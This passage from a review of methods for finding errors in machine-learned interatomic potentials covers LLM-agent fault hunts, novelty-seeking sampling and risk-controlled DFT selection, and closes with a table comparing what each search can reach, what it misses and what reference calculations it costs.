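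The usual reference check could also miss this fault. If a developer labels an oxygen-covered nickel surface with the same Materials Project settings, the resulting energy includes the correction and may agree with the potential's energy. The error appears only in the comparison with the clean surface. Checking the forces as the oxygen approaches would be more informative, because the DFT forces don't include the potential's spurious repulsion, whether or not the correction is applied.

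Simulation stability was no better at revealing the fault. In tests of a reaction that makes methane, the fault shifted the energies of four of five steps involving oxygen by 2.4 to 5.1 electronvolts, but a short simulation with few adsorbed molecules looked the same as the committee's.

These runs show that the approach can work, but not how often it does. Warford and colleagues had reported the label fault in print before the agents found it, and Okuno and colleagues cannot rule out that the language model had learned of it in training. Okuno and colleagues did not compare the agents with random, rule-based or expert searches. They report that the agents rarely propose kinds of failure outside their written list of rules.

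A third run shows that even DFT may not be able to confirm or rule out a finding. The agents flagged SevenNet-Omni for predicting that two antimony atoms still attract each other strongly when they are 4.5 ångströms apart, and for similar predictions about three pairs of metal atoms. Checking the pairs would take only 32 small DFT calculations, but standard DFT is unreliable for some of these pairs.

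### Searching for new structures

A search can also ignore the model's uncertainty and look for structures unlike those already in the data. Wang, Rao and Zhu (2026), in *Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials*, describe the surroundings of each atom by a list of numbers called a fingerprint. They run molecular dynamics with the biased energy

E − kS, with S = (1/N) Σ_i log(N d_i),

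where N is the number of atoms, d_i is the distance from atom i's fingerprint to the most similar one in the same structure, and k sets the strength of the bias. The bias pushes the atoms towards surroundings that differ from one another.

A second step keeps a structure only if it noticeably increases log det Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of all fingerprints collected so far. The determinant measures how large a region the data cover. For two independent features with variances 4 and 1, the determinant is 4. Raising the first variance to 5 increases it by 25%, while raising the second to 2 doubles it. The step therefore favours structures that differ from the existing data in directions where those data vary little.

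Wang and colleagues compared this method with random frames from ordinary simulations, using 800 training structures for each. On carbon, training on the method's structures gave an energy error of 4.2 meV per atom, compared with 42.8 for random frames, but the test structures came from the same biased search as the method's training data. On an independent test set of equilibrium structures and frames from ordinary simulations, the method's advantage in energy was smaller, and training on random frames gave more accurate forces and stresses.

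| Training data for carbon | Energy error (meV/atom) | Force error (meV/Å) | Stress error (GPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures chosen for novelty | 6.4 | 61.9 | 2.05 |
| Random simulation frames | 10.2 | 40.5 | 1.30 |
| 80% novel structures, 20% frames with small forces | 6.5 | 51.0 | 1.32 |

The selection step discards structures close to equilibrium because they resemble one another, but a simulation spends most of its time in such structures. Replacing a fifth of the data with near-equilibrium structures corrected the stresses but closed only about half of the gap in force error. A search for high uncertainty could have the same problem, since it also adds mostly unusual structures.

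On the independent tests, the novelty method also had lower energy errors for silicon and table salt, by factors of 1.4 and 4.6. However, the paper reports pools of only 645 and 524 novel structures for these materials, so it is unclear how the training sets reached 800.

*Enhanced Representation-Based Sampling for the Efficient Generation of Datasets* instead averages the fingerprints over the whole system and pushes the simulation away from averages it has already visited. For liquid water, the researchers ran two active-learning workflows that differed only in this bias, each ending with 115 training structures. The biased workflow had lower force errors on a published water data set in every round, although the gap narrowed. It also reproduced molecular diffusion better.

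The same work compared the novelty bias with uncertainty-driven dynamics on a viscous ionic liquid, and the novelty bias produced larger displacements. Only a few settings of the uncertainty bias helped noticeably, and every run with the narrowest one stopped within 100 steps. The novelty bias worked over a wider range of settings, but it also broke molecules when it was strong.

A search for novel structures can find ones for which all the models make similar but wrong predictions. But it can also find structures that the potential already predicts well, and novelty gives no estimate of the error. Such a search is therefore better suited to broadening a training set than to finding the worst failures with a few reference calculations.

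### Limiting the error in a given pool

*Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ryu, Jung and colleagues, 2026) selects structures from an existing pool to send to DFT and keeps the potential's prediction for the rest. A small network, trained on structures with known errors, estimates the potential's error on each structure from 350 geometric features. Every structure whose estimated error exceeds a threshold λ goes to DFT.

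The threshold comes from a separate set of n labelled molecules. For molecule i, let L_i(λ) be the total error of the structures that would keep the potential's prediction, capped at B. The method picks the highest λ that satisfies

(Σ_i L_i(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the error per molecule that the user accepts. The added B allows for the worst case on a new molecule. With 99 molecules, B = 10 and ε = 0.3, the remaining errors may add up to at most 20. With only nine molecules, even zero error would break the limit, so everything goes to DFT.

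This guarantees that the expected capped error on a new molecule is at most ε, provided the molecule comes from the same population as the labelled ones. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the error estimates are, but more structures go to DFT when they are poor. The table shows the average over eight combinations of data set and potential, with ε set to 30% of the average error per molecule in the network's training data.

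| How the method ranks structures | Share of the pool sent to DFT |
|---|---|
| True errors (the ideal case) | 54.4% |
| Errors estimated from structure | 57.8% |
| Disagreement between three potentials | 61.9% |
| Random order | 71.6% |

Disagreement did worst where the pool's DFT settings differed from those used for the potentials' training data. The potentials then shared much of their error, part of which came from the difference in settings. Where the settings matched more closely, a committee whose disagreement had been fitted to known errors did slightly better than the structural estimate.

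The shares in the table leave out the labels needed beforehand. Ryu and colleagues used 40% of the molecules to train the network and 20% to set the threshold, so DFT covered roughly 83% of all structures. The method saves more DFT calculations when a developer can reuse these labels for several similar pools.

The guarantee does not cover structures found by a gradient search, because they come from a different population than the labelled molecules. It also covers only the chosen measure of error. In three of the eight combinations, replacing some predictions with DFT made it harder to identify a molecule's lowest-energy shape, because the potential's errors had previously cancelled between shapes.

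### The search methods side by side

None of these works compares its method with a direct uncertainty-seeking search using the same potential, starting data and number of labels. The table therefore compares what the methods can find and what they require, not how well they perform.

| Search method | Signal | What it can reach | What it misses | Reference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct uncertainty-seeking search | Gradient of an uncertainty, usually ensemble disagreement | New arrangements of a seed's atoms | Shared errors, other elements, regions beyond a peak in uncertainty | One calculation per structure kept, such as 60 for ammonia or 543 for zeolites |
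| CAGO (Cezar and colleagues) | Disagreement rescaled to an expected error | Structures with a moderate, chosen error | Unusually large shared errors, other elements | About 80 to 350 structures for liquid water |
| Uncertainty-biased simulation | Gradient of an uncertainty, plus thermal motion | Realistic structures, including some across energy barriers | Shared errors, slow motions with weak forces | One calculation per structure kept, such as 200 for aluminium |
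| Proof-Carrying Materials (Basu and Chakraborty) | Stored differences between a potential and DFT | Other chemical compositions | Failures that depend on how the atoms are arranged | No new calculations for the search, but a large DFT database |
| MLIP Detective (Okuno and colleagues) | Disagreement across separately trained models, and physical rules | Faults along reaction paths or across groups of materials | Errors that all the models share and that break no listed rule | None during the search, and 50 to confirm one barrier |
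| Novelty-seeking simulation (Wang and colleagues; *Enhanced Representation-Based Sampling*) | Difference from structures already seen | Unfamiliar structures, even where models agree | Errors on familiar structures | 115 training structures for water, up to 800 per material elsewhere |
| Risk-controlled selection (Ryu and colleagues) | Error estimated from structure | The riskiest structures in a given pool | Everything outside the pool | 57.8% of the pool on average, plus the labels for training and calibration |
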